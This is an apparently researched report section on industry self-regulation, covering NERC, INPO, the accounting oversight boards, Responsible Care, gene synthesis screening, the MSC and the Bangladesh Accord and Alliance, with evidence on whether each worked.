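The ballot gives the industry its greatest power over the process, because companies can vote down a rule that would cost them money. One of the standards that FERC demanded in 2023, which required solar and wind plants to stay connected through brief disturbances, failed several ballots because the companies disagreed over how far to excuse older equipment that was expensive to modify. In 2024 NERC's board used for the first time a power it had gained in 2011 to bypass the ballot when companies blocked a response to a FERC order. NERC held a conference with the companies, the drafters revised the text, and the final ballot passed in time for the deadline.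 FERC had approved a wider version of this power in 2023, which lets the board order a standard in extraordinary circumstances even when FERC has not asked for one.

NERC relies on six regional organisations for enforcement. They audit companies, make spot checks and take companies' reports of their own breaches. For most of the time since 2007 they have covered 1,200 to 1,400 companies, and the number passed 1,800 when NERC began registering more owners of wind and solar plants. When a regional organisation finds a breach, it normally negotiates a settlement. NERC files the penalty with FERC, and it takes effect after 30 days unless the company or FERC asks for a review. NERC's maximum penalty is now about $1.29 million per breach per day.

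Florida Power & Light paid $25 million to settle charges over a 2008 blackout, but most penalties are far smaller. In October 2009 NERC cleared part of a backlog by filing 564 penalties at once, of which 541 carried no fine and the other 23 totaled $91,000. Since 2015 NERC has let companies correct minor breaches without a penalty. In 2017 and again in 2022, FERC refused NERC's requests to tell FERC and the public less about these breaches.

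Since the standards became mandatory, no contact between a tree and a power line has set off a cascading blackout. The worst outage from such contact, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers. First and Faugust, who as FERC lawyers have no reason to understate the programme's success, allow that this record may be "sheer luck". Two large blackouts, in Florida in 2008 and in the Southwest in 2011, happened partly because operators did not know the state of their own system, which was an old problem.

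Texas is the strongest evidence against the scheme. After a cold spell forced power stations off the grid in February 2011, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that owners protect their plants against freezing. NERC responded with a voluntary guideline. In February 2021 a colder storm cut power to more than four million Texas homes and businesses, and the state counted 246 deaths. Mandatory cold-weather standards followed. FERC had been able to order them throughout the decade, so legal force had not stopped the industry from waiting for a disaster before writing strict rules.

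NERC's income is more secure than it was before 2005. The law now requires end users of electricity to fund NERC, and FERC approves its budget, so a utility that dislikes a ruling cannot retaliate by withholding dues.

### INPO and "hostages of each other"

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within weeks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, had other reactors by the same manufacturer shut down for changes, and it stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. Both measures hurt companies that had played no part in the accident. In October a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities were already planning a body to do this, and in December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta.

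Another serious accident might have closed every nuclear plant in the country, so each operator's future depended on the worst operator. The policy scholar Joseph Rees named his study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after this predicament. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, recognizing it led the utilities to commit to INPO and give it ample authority to press individual members for change. The utilities kept control of INPO's board, which the NRC described as consisting at one point of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities.

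About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks inspecting each plant. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work instead of only checking paperwork against regulations. The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers and gives the chief executive a confidential report that rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

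The ratings matter most at the annual meeting of chief executives in Atlanta. INPO's president goes through the plants' ratings in a closed session, so a chief executive with a poorly rated plant has to sit among his peers while they hear about it. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations is compulsory. It also reports that Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two Michigan reactors but knew less about its coal-fired units in Ohio.

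**Insurance.** Reactor owners face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, every reactor owner must contribute to a common fund if damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own cover. The utilities also insure their plants through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. In *Why is INPO far more effective*, a blog post scornful of the NRC, Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

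Federal rules oblige reactor owners to carry property insurance, so the insurer acts as a gatekeeper. A utility may legally leave INPO, but it would then struggle to keep its reactor running. This makes membership binding in a way that the original NERC's never was. INPO's individual recommendations bind less tightly, since a utility can keep its membership, accept a poor rating and pay the higher premium. (The proposal that insurers should play the same part for AI belongs to the question of whether an industry-run body would work there.)

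For years INPO's inspectors had criticised the management of the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO took its complaints to the company's senior executives, who did little. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

Philadelphia Electric at first treated this as operator misconduct, but INPO blamed the management. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company that the conduct at Peach Bottom was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's president resigned, its chairman retired, and the NRC fined the company $1.25 million. The plant restarted in 1989, two years after the shutdown.

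Rees drew a mixed lesson from the case. Pressure from other executives failed for years because the company was willing to put up with it, and succeeded after the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money. But the NRC's order did not settle who should run the company, and INPO's detailed knowledge of the plant and its standing among utility executives helped force a change in leadership. On this reading, INPO depends on the public regulator but also does something the regulator finds hard to do.

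Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO was not the only cause. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required new equipment and better training, and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. Utilities also earned more when their plants ran without interruption. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff. Because INPO and the NRC oversaw nearly every American reactor at the same time, no group of plants shows what would have happened under only one of them.

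INPO's worst known miss after Peach Bottom was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the high-pressure cooling water. INPO's evaluators and the NRC's inspectors had both missed the corrosion, which had been going on for years. Peer review works poorly when the visiting experts overlook the same problems as the plant's own staff.

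INPO does not publish its evaluations or ratings. Its defenders argue that operators would hide their mistakes if reports could reach newspapers or plaintiffs' lawyers, and that chief executives will accept blunt criticism only in private. But people who live near a plant cannot find out whether the industry rates it among the worst. Outside researchers also cannot compare the ratings with what later happened at each plant, and Rees had to rely heavily on interviews with insiders.

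The Critical Mass Energy Project, an arm of the consumer group Public Citizen, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for reports that INPO had given the NRC. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit ruled against it, holding that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally make public. Public Citizen then obtained leaked INPO evaluations, and in 1993 it reported that the NRC's public assessments of the same plants had left out many of the problems INPO had found.

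The same group had more success when it challenged the NRC over the training of plant workers. In 1982 Congress had told the NRC to set training requirements, but the NRC relied instead on a programme in which INPO accredits the utilities' courses. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit held that this did not satisfy the law, because Congress had wanted binding requirements. The NRC issued a rule in 1993 that still leaves much of the practical work to INPO's accreditation, so this part of INPO's job is now co-regulation.

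### The accountants' Public Oversight Board

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays them. In the early 1970s several large American companies collapsed soon after their auditors had approved their accounts. One of them, the insurer Equity Funding, had invented tens of thousands of policyholders. In December 1976 the staff of Senator Lee Metcalf's subcommittee proposed that the federal government set auditing standards itself and inspect the big audit firms.

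Within a year, the profession's national association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), responded by setting up a section for firms that audited public companies. It also created the Public Oversight Board, made up of five eminent outsiders, to monitor the section's work. The board's first chairman was John McCloy, a former president of the World Bank.

Every three years each firm hired another accounting firm to review its quality controls. The board's staff monitored these peer reviews, but the board did not inspect auditors itself. Like the producers on Hollywood's appeal juries, each reviewer knew that it would be judged in turn. No large accounting firm ever failed a review. After a lawsuit over an allegedly bad audit, a separate committee asked whether the firm's procedures needed correcting, but it did not decide whether the auditors had been at fault.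 The board could not punish anyone or compel anyone to hand over documents.

INPO also used peer review, with better results. Its reviewers worked for a permanent central staff, and a poor rating could raise a plant's insurance bill and embarrass its chief executive in front of other utilities' chief executives. A nuclear accident at one utility also threatened all the rest, whereas an accounting firm could gain clients from a competitor's scandal.

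The board's money came from dues that the accounting firms paid to the AICPA's section. After an investigation for the SEC found that PricewaterhouseCoopers had committed more than 8,000 breaches of the rules restricting auditors' investments in their clients, the SEC asked the board to check whether other large firms had similar problems. In May 2000 the section's executive committee, which the firms controlled, told the board it would not pay for the reviews. The profession agreed to a new charter in 2001 that gave the board a more secure budget, but the firms had already shown that they could stop an investigation of themselves by refusing to pay for it.

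Enron, the energy trader that had backed NERC's bill, went bankrupt in December 2001. At the start of January 2002 the accounting profession published Deloitte's peer review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which gave the firm a clean report. Days later Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed many documents about Enron.

On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, proposed a new private body to discipline auditors without consulting the Public Oversight Board. Three days later the board's members voted to close it, and it shut that spring. Its chairman, Charles Bowsher, a former head of Congress's audit office, thought Pitt's plan left the profession too much influence.

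Congress might still have settled for something like Pitt's plan, since the accountants lobbied hard against a stronger bill. Then in June the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed that it had misstated its accounts by $3.8 billion. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed the Senate by 99 votes to none and became law on 30 July 2002.

### The regulator that replaced it

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Legally it is a private non-profit corporation, but the accountants do not control it:

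| | Public Oversight Board | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Dues from accounting firms | Fees from public companies and brokers |
| Inspections | Other accounting firms, every three years | Its own staff, every year for the largest firms |
| Power over a firm | None of its own | Can fine it or bar it from auditing public companies |
| Supervisor | None | The SEC, which appoints the members and approves the budget and rules |

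No more than two of the five members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board may be certified accountants. Only firms registered with the board may audit public companies, so a firm that withdraws its registration must give up that work. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected board members too strongly against dismissal, and since then the SEC has been able to remove them at will.

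The PCAOB's inspectors have found many more problems than the peer reviews did. In 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, the auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinion. The share fell to 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the rate for audits in general, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier ones.

The new regulator was also vulnerable to the industry. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. It used the lists to improve its files before the inspectors arrived, and paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019. Firms would have had no need to steal such lists under peer review, so the theft suggests that they took the new inspections seriously.

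In 2025 the PCAOB came close to abolition. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved its duties into the SEC, but the Senate's rules for such bills kept the measure out of the final law. That July the chairwoman, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new leadership. By July 2026 Demetrios Logothetis was chairman and the board was asking for public comments on its goals up to 2030 (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB wants input on its draft strategic plan*). Another new member, Kyle Hauptman, took his oath at the SEC in August (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*).

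The PCAOB's new leadership has been loosening its predecessors' rules. The board has proposed dropping the part of a 2024 standard that would have made the largest auditors hire an outside expert to judge their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August 2026 it was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

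The PCAOB invited comments on its agendas for new rules and research for the first time, and revised the agendas by October, according to Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*. Inviting comments may help accounting firms most, because they have more staff and money for answering such requests than individual investors do.

The Public Oversight Board depended on the profession for its money, whereas the PCAOB depends on the SEC for its members and budget. The PCAOB is therefore likely to be as strict as the SEC's current leadership wants. In November 2026 it approved its strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Its 2025 budget was about $400 million.

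## Industry codes in chemicals and synthetic DNA, 1988 to 2026

Chemical companies, like nuclear operators, were all damaged when one of them had a disaster. Their code, Responsible Care, had no inspectors like INPO's and no insurer behind it, and it has stayed voluntary since it reached the United States in 1988. It is unusually easy to test because American chemical plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not their owners have joined. Companies that make DNA to order wrote their own code in 2009, and some have since asked governments to make its main rule compulsory.

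### From Bhopal to Responsible Care

In the early 1980s Dow's Canadian subsidiary surveyed people living at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those farther away judged it by the chemical industry as a whole, however well it ran its own plants (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004).

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions, also called Responsible Care, in 1979. A dozen members agreed to sign it in 1983. Several others balked, partly because their lawyers feared that, after an accident, a judge might use it as the standard of proper conduct.

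On 3 December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing between 3,000 and 10,000 people. That year the Canadian association made the statement a condition of membership, hoping to avoid the kind of regulation its members saw spreading in the United States. Company experts then drafted six codes that covered a chemical from the laboratory to disposal. A panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, sent each draft back about six times.

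The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade association now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the programme in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

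These codes specified what a company had to manage but set no limits on pollution. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper, as King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

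### Testing the effect on pollution

King and Lenox asked whether Responsible Care members cut toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used federal Toxic Release Inventory data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants.

Some chemicals do far more harm than others, so King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals for which the government treats even a small spill as an emergency. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they predicted a plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

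From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members of similar size, public profile and initial dirtiness. The gap was small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8, but chance alone would rarely produce it. King and Lenox then compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between members and non-members. The gap was in the same direction, but they could no longer distinguish it from zero, because this test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

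They also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1989 non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Members could therefore truthfully publish charts of falling pollution, but the charts were not evidence that the code had worked.

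### Why dirtier firms join

Larger and better-known firms were more likely to belong, as one would expect of companies with reputations to protect. But firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to belong, as were firms in the dirtier branches of the industry.

A dirty firm has more to learn from other members because it has not yet made the cheap improvements. It is also more likely to be targeted by lawsuits, campaigners and inspectors, and membership is a form of insurance against them. After an accident, the firm can cite the code as proof that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox compare the code to a smoke screen, because outsiders find it harder to pick out careless companies when careful ones display the same commitment. A clean firm gains less from membership, and without inspections or penalties, membership costs a dirty firm little.

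This makes the effect of the code hard to measure. If firms joined because they found pollution hard to cut, their slow progress might reflect that difficulty rather than a fault in the programme. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate these explanations with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but have no direct effect on its pollution.

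Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the circumstances of a firm's other plants to predict whether it belonged to Responsible Care. This relies on the fact that a whole company joins, while each plant has its own emissions. For example, if local pressure on Dow's plant in New Jersey made Dow more likely to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana would also become a member's plant, although the pressure in New Jersey would not directly affect emissions in Louisiana. For the full sample, which included firms with a single plant, they used two other predictors: whether the firm had been in the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

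The final version of their study, published in 2013, followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by an average of 4% a year, so the gap equaled about four years of reductions.

The size of this harm is uncertain. In an earlier draft, with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that the effect on pollution per employee was between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. The method also assumes that firms with a long history in the trade association did not differ from others in any other way that affected their pollution. But both versions of the paper, like King and Lenox's study, are evidence against the claim that the code made members noticeably cleaner.

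The same two economists found a more favourable result for accidents. They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave a much smaller benefit, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Companies have their own reasons to prevent explosions, which can kill staff, wreck equipment and bring bad publicity. Routine emissions seldom do any of this, so a code without penalties may be enough to prevent accidents but too weak to reduce pollution.

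### The reputation commons

A commons is a resource that many people share and each has reason to overuse, such as a fishery. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, applied the idea to an industry's reputation. When outsiders punish firms as a group or cannot tell them apart, the firms share a "reputation commons" that any one of them can damage.

Barnett and King measured the damage through share prices. They studied 92 accidents that each injured or killed someone, and followed 735 firms with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000. For each accident, they compared the firms' share prices over the next five days with the prices they would otherwise have expected. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme.

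The company responsible for an accident lost about 1% of its value on average, and more if a worker died. Other chemical companies also lost value, and these spillover losses grew after Bhopal, then shrank once Responsible Care was in place. Under the programme, an accident at a member company did less harm to the rest of the industry than one at a non-member. Memories of Bhopal were also fading by the 1990s, which may account for some of the change over time but not for the difference between members and non-members.

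King and Lenox had suggested how a programme could help an industry's reputation without making its members cut pollution any faster. Pollution damages a chemical company's reputation only if people notice and object, so a trade association can protect its members by changing what the public believes. If the accident study is right, however, investors also had a sound reason for confidence, because members' plants were safer.

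The public was harder to persuade. Canada's chemical industry association bought national advertising and ran courses for journalists and teachers, but its own survey in 1999 still found low public confidence in the industry.

### Outside inspectors

The Canadian programme added outside checks first. From 1993, members had to publish emissions data, and in 1994 the association introduced external verification by teams that included local residents. The association also asked one company to leave for neglecting the code's rules on public outreach. By 1999, members had cut total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% from the 1992 level while increasing output. Moffet and colleagues credit part of this to the programme, which pushed the slower companies to follow the leaders, and part to legal limits, government reporting rules and government-run voluntary schemes.

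Verification did not guarantee good behaviour. In 1995 a member company, Tioxide, received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental laws. The association had long said that voluntary schemes need a government willing to regulate, but it increasingly cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members. It also lobbied against some of the new powers the government wanted in the Canadian Environmental Protection Act.

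Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, studied the Australian version of Responsible Care and expected the gap between large and small firms to cause trouble. Multinationals had more of a corporate image to protect and more means to change than smaller firms did. He recommended co-regulation, with the government and outside auditors sharing oversight.

The American association moved more slowly. In 1996 it added a voluntary peer review of members' management systems, which did not check emissions or compliance with the law. In 2002 it announced compulsory certification by independent auditors, which began in 2005. Every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

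King believes that his research with Lenox helped bring this about. He wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, after some resistance, the industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining members. He cites a federal government report that credited the research with a direct role. The research was probably not the only cause, since King and Lenox had noted in 2000 that the programme was already moving towards outside verification. Vidovic and colleagues point to another cause. Laws covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so membership no longer distinguished a company from its competitors.

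By then, some members could say little in defence of the old system. In The Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a Georgia-Pacific manager said the company believed in the programme's goals but could give no specifics about its compliance.

The best test of certification compares members' plants before and after 2005 with other chemical plants over the same years. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) did this for 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, again correcting for firms' choice to join, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic used the same approach on 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

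The most likely explanation is that auditors confirm only that a company has a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, while the company still chooses the goals. King and Lenox had called for informed outsiders who could also impose penalties, but certification mainly provided inspection. Both tests stop in 2010, so they cannot rule out a later benefit.

The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 plants are under third-party audit and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, these numbers don't show whether members improve faster than other companies, which King and Lenox asked in 2000.

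### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A gene synthesis company builds DNA from a sequence that a customer sends it, and posts the result. In 2002 American scientists used made-to-order DNA to assemble a working poliovirus, which showed that someone could obtain a dangerous virus without ever having a sample of it. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol:

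1. Software compares every ordered gene with databases of known sequences, including those of regulated pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a close match, a trained person reviews the order, since many harmless genes resemble dangerous ones.
3. The company checks who the customer is, and sends sequences from regulated pathogens only to legitimate laboratories with a stated use for them.
4. It keeps records for at least eight years.

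The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. It has no power over the other companies, only some of which screen their orders. A second industry group, based in Germany, wrote its own code in 2009. The consortium's original protocol covered whole genes but not the short strands that a skilled buyer can join together.

Screening can fail even when companies attempt it. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped the fragments, which were legal to sell.

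In 2010 the US health department first asked companies to screen customers and any order of 200 or more DNA letters, with no penalty for refusing. In 2024 the White House science office went further with a framework that told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. A company that refused to screen would have lost those customers.

In May 2025, shortly after the rule took effect, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order called for stronger enforcement and a plan to cover buyers who use no federal money, a gap that AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes. The office did not release a new version by the deadline.

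On 29 January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill to close the gap, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. It would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describes screening as "immediately needed" and as a stopgap while the government works out a wider policy.

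Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory across the EU, subject to agreement by the European Parliament and the member states. The American bill was also still a proposal in early March 2026, so Britain, the EU and the United States all lacked a general law requiring companies to screen.

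### Why companies that screened asked for a law

Screening adds a cost to every order, and the customer who pays for it gets nothing extra. A hypothetical company might sell a gene for $100 and keep $10 after costs, including $4 for screening. A competitor that does not screen could charge $96 and still keep $10. If better machines halve the price of the gene while screening still costs $4, the competitor's advantage grows from 4% of the price to 8%. Gene prices have fallen steeply since 2009, so companies that follow the screening protocol have come under growing competitive pressure.

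A law would remove this advantage by making every seller pay. Careful electricity companies supported NERC's request for federal control for the same reason. A law would also end free riding, since no seller could benefit from the industry's reputation without paying to protect it.

Responsible Care gave chemical companies no reason to want its code made law, because they could meet it cheaply and lost little business to competitors outside it. They gained more by using the code as an argument against regulation. By contrast, a company that follows an expensive rule loses money for as long as its competitors can ignore it, so its request for a law is some evidence that the voluntary rule was costly.

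The request can also serve a company's interests by putting smaller competitors at a disadvantage. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *CHS commends senators' new bill to create federal biotech security framework* (2026) praises the American bill for standards that "many leading US biotech firms" already apply. These firms would have few new costs, while a small competitor would have to set up a screening system and find someone qualified to review the matches. Two nonprofits now offer free screening software, which lowers that barrier. A law in one country would also expose its companies to cheaper foreign sellers unless it covered imported DNA.

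## Partnerships between companies and their critics, 1993 to 2026

Environmental and labour advocates sent the Canadian chemical industry's draft codes back for changes, but only the companies could adopt them. A multistakeholder partnership gives such critics a vote. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies well-managed forests, was an early example. Environmental groups, timber businesses and indigenous organisations founded it in 1993, a year after governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on a forest treaty.

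Most partnerships divide the votes on a board or assembly among groups. The FSC's members, for example, sit in economic, social and environmental chambers with a third of the votes each, so timber companies cannot outvote the others by recruiting more members. Most partnerships also write a standard, and an outside auditor, whom the company usually pays, checks whether the company meets it. Some let the company put a label on its products, and big retailers can become gatekeepers by refusing to stock goods without it.

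### The Marine Stewardship Council

Unilever, which owned the Birds Eye brand, was one of the world's largest buyers of frozen fish. After the cod fishery off Newfoundland collapsed in 1992, Unilever had reason to worry about its supplies. No single buyer could protect a fish stock while others bought from the fleets depleting it. In 1996 Unilever and the conservation charity WWF announced a plan for a certification scheme. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) opened the next year and became independent of both founders in 1999.

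Trustees run the MSC, and a council of fishing companies, scientists and campaigners advises them. Campaigners therefore have less formal power than in the FSC, where they hold a fixed share of the votes.

A fishery that wants the label hires an accredited auditor, who scores it on the health of the fish stock, its effect on other marine life and the quality of its management. It fails if it scores below 60 out of 100 on any indicator, or averages below 80 in any of the three areas. A fishery that scores between 60 and 80 on an indicator can still use the label if it promises to improve by a deadline. The certificate lasts five years, with yearly checks.

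By the early 2020s, fisheries certified by the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) landed about 15% of the world's wild marine catch. The MSC label does not cover farmed fish or certify working conditions on board, although the MSC excludes companies with recent convictions for forced labour.

Many critics think the standard is too lenient. In 2012 the fisheries scientist Rainer Froese and the lawyer Alexander Proelss found that 31% of the MSC-certified stocks they could assess were both depleted and still being overfished. The MSC replied that their definition of "overfished" was stricter than the one most fisheries managers use. Another study that year, co-written by MSC staff, found that 74% of certified stocks were above the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, compared with 44% of uncertified ones. Certified stocks can be healthier on average than uncertified ones even if a sizeable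 minority are in poor shape. The comparison cannot show that certification caused the difference, because well-run fisheries qualify most easily.

Critics also object to the incentives. Fisheries hire their own auditors, and the MSC earns most of its income from royalties on labelled fish, so it earns more when more fish qualifies. Opponents can take an objection to an independent adjudicator, but Claire Christian and colleagues found in 2013 that only one of 19 formal objections had succeeded. In 2020 WWF itself objected to the certification of a Japanese company's Atlantic bluefin tuna fishery and lost.

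Retailers gave the MSC label its commercial force, but they could also decide to accept other standards. Walmart pledged in 2006 to buy its wild-caught fresh and frozen fish from certified fisheries, which made the standard hard for many suppliers to refuse. In 2012, most of Alaska's big salmon processors left the MSC and backed a rival certificate. Walmart at first insisted on the MSC label, but after protests from Alaska's politicians it agreed in 2014 to accept other schemes.

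### The Accord and the Alliance in Bangladesh

Unions and labour groups drafted a safety agreement for Bangladesh's clothing factories that would take effect once four companies signed. By the end of 2012 only two had, PVH (the owner of Calvin Klein) and the German retailer Tchibo. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed 1,138 people, according to Thomas, Hlavkova and El-Hosseny in *Bangladesh Accord arbitrations signal new beginnings*. Auditors had visited some of these factories for Western buyers, but their job did not include checking the strength of the building.

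Within weeks, dozens of brands, including H&M, Primark and Adidas, signed an expanded version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The Accord was a five-year contract between brands and unions. Independent engineers would inspect every supplier's factory and publish the results. The brands had to agree prices that let suppliers afford repairs, make suppliers carry them out by set deadlines, and stop buying from any factory that refused. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, with a chair from the UN's International Labour Organization. A union could complain to this committee that a brand had broken its promises, and then go to binding arbitration.

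The arbitration clause kept many American companies out of the Accord. Gap said it would sign if the Accord changed how disputes were settled, because it feared lawsuits in American courts. In July 2013 Gap, Walmart, Target and other North American retailers launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. NYU Stern (2017), a business school's research brief, lists governments, charities and unions among the Alliance's founders, but the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights network, says North American companies created it. The Campaign was not neutral, because it had helped to set up the Accord, but the Alliance's structure supports its account. Only companies were members. They agreed to pay for inspections and training, and outsiders sat on the board, but no union could take a member to arbitration.

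The Accord therefore began as a proposal from the companies' critics, while the Alliance was a company-proposed body. Both worked in the same country, in the same industry and after the same disaster:

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 200 brands from more than 20 countries, with global and Bangladeshi unions | Fewer than 30 companies, mostly North American |
| Factories | More than 1,600 | Several hundred |
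| Repairs completed | About 85% by mid-2018, over 90% later | 93% by the end of 2018 |
| Who could enforce it | Unions, through arbitration | The companies themselves |
| Arbitration cases | Two, both settled | None |
| First term | 2013 to 2018 | 2013 to 2018 |
| Afterwards | New binding agreements in 2018, 2021 and 2023 | A smaller voluntary programme |

On repairs alone, the Alliance did about as well as the Accord. According to its last report, summarised in Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*, the most urgent repairs were also 90% complete, and 428 factories had finished everything important in their original plans. The two schemes' percentages are not strictly comparable, because each scheme counted its own list of defects. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018) also reports that the Alliance had expelled 178 factories for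 making too little progress. If the Alliance left their unfinished repairs out of the total, its percentage rose without those buildings becoming safer. International Business Times' *Bangladesh Garment Factories* reported that some critics had found an earlier Alliance report short on specifics. Still, the gap in the figures is too small to show that arbitration produced more repairs.

The likely reason is that both schemes put the same pressure on factory owners. NYU's business school counted nearly 250 brands and some 2,800 inspected factories across the two schemes, and an owner expelled from either one lost many customers at once. The government, with help from the International Labour Organization, inspected the export factories that belonged to neither. The first round of those inspections ended in December 2015, but repairs there fell far behind those in both brand schemes. Some factories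 also supplied brands from both groups, so the Accord may have raised the Alliance's standards. For both reasons, comparing the two schemes cannot show what the Alliance would have achieved without a binding competitor.

In 2016 two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The unions alleged that the brands had neither made their suppliers finish repairs on time nor negotiated prices that let the suppliers pay for them, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. In September 2017 the tribunal rejected the brands' argument that the claims could not go ahead. Both brands then settled. They paid more than $2.3 million towards making factories safe, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018), and the tribunal closed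 the cases in July 2018.

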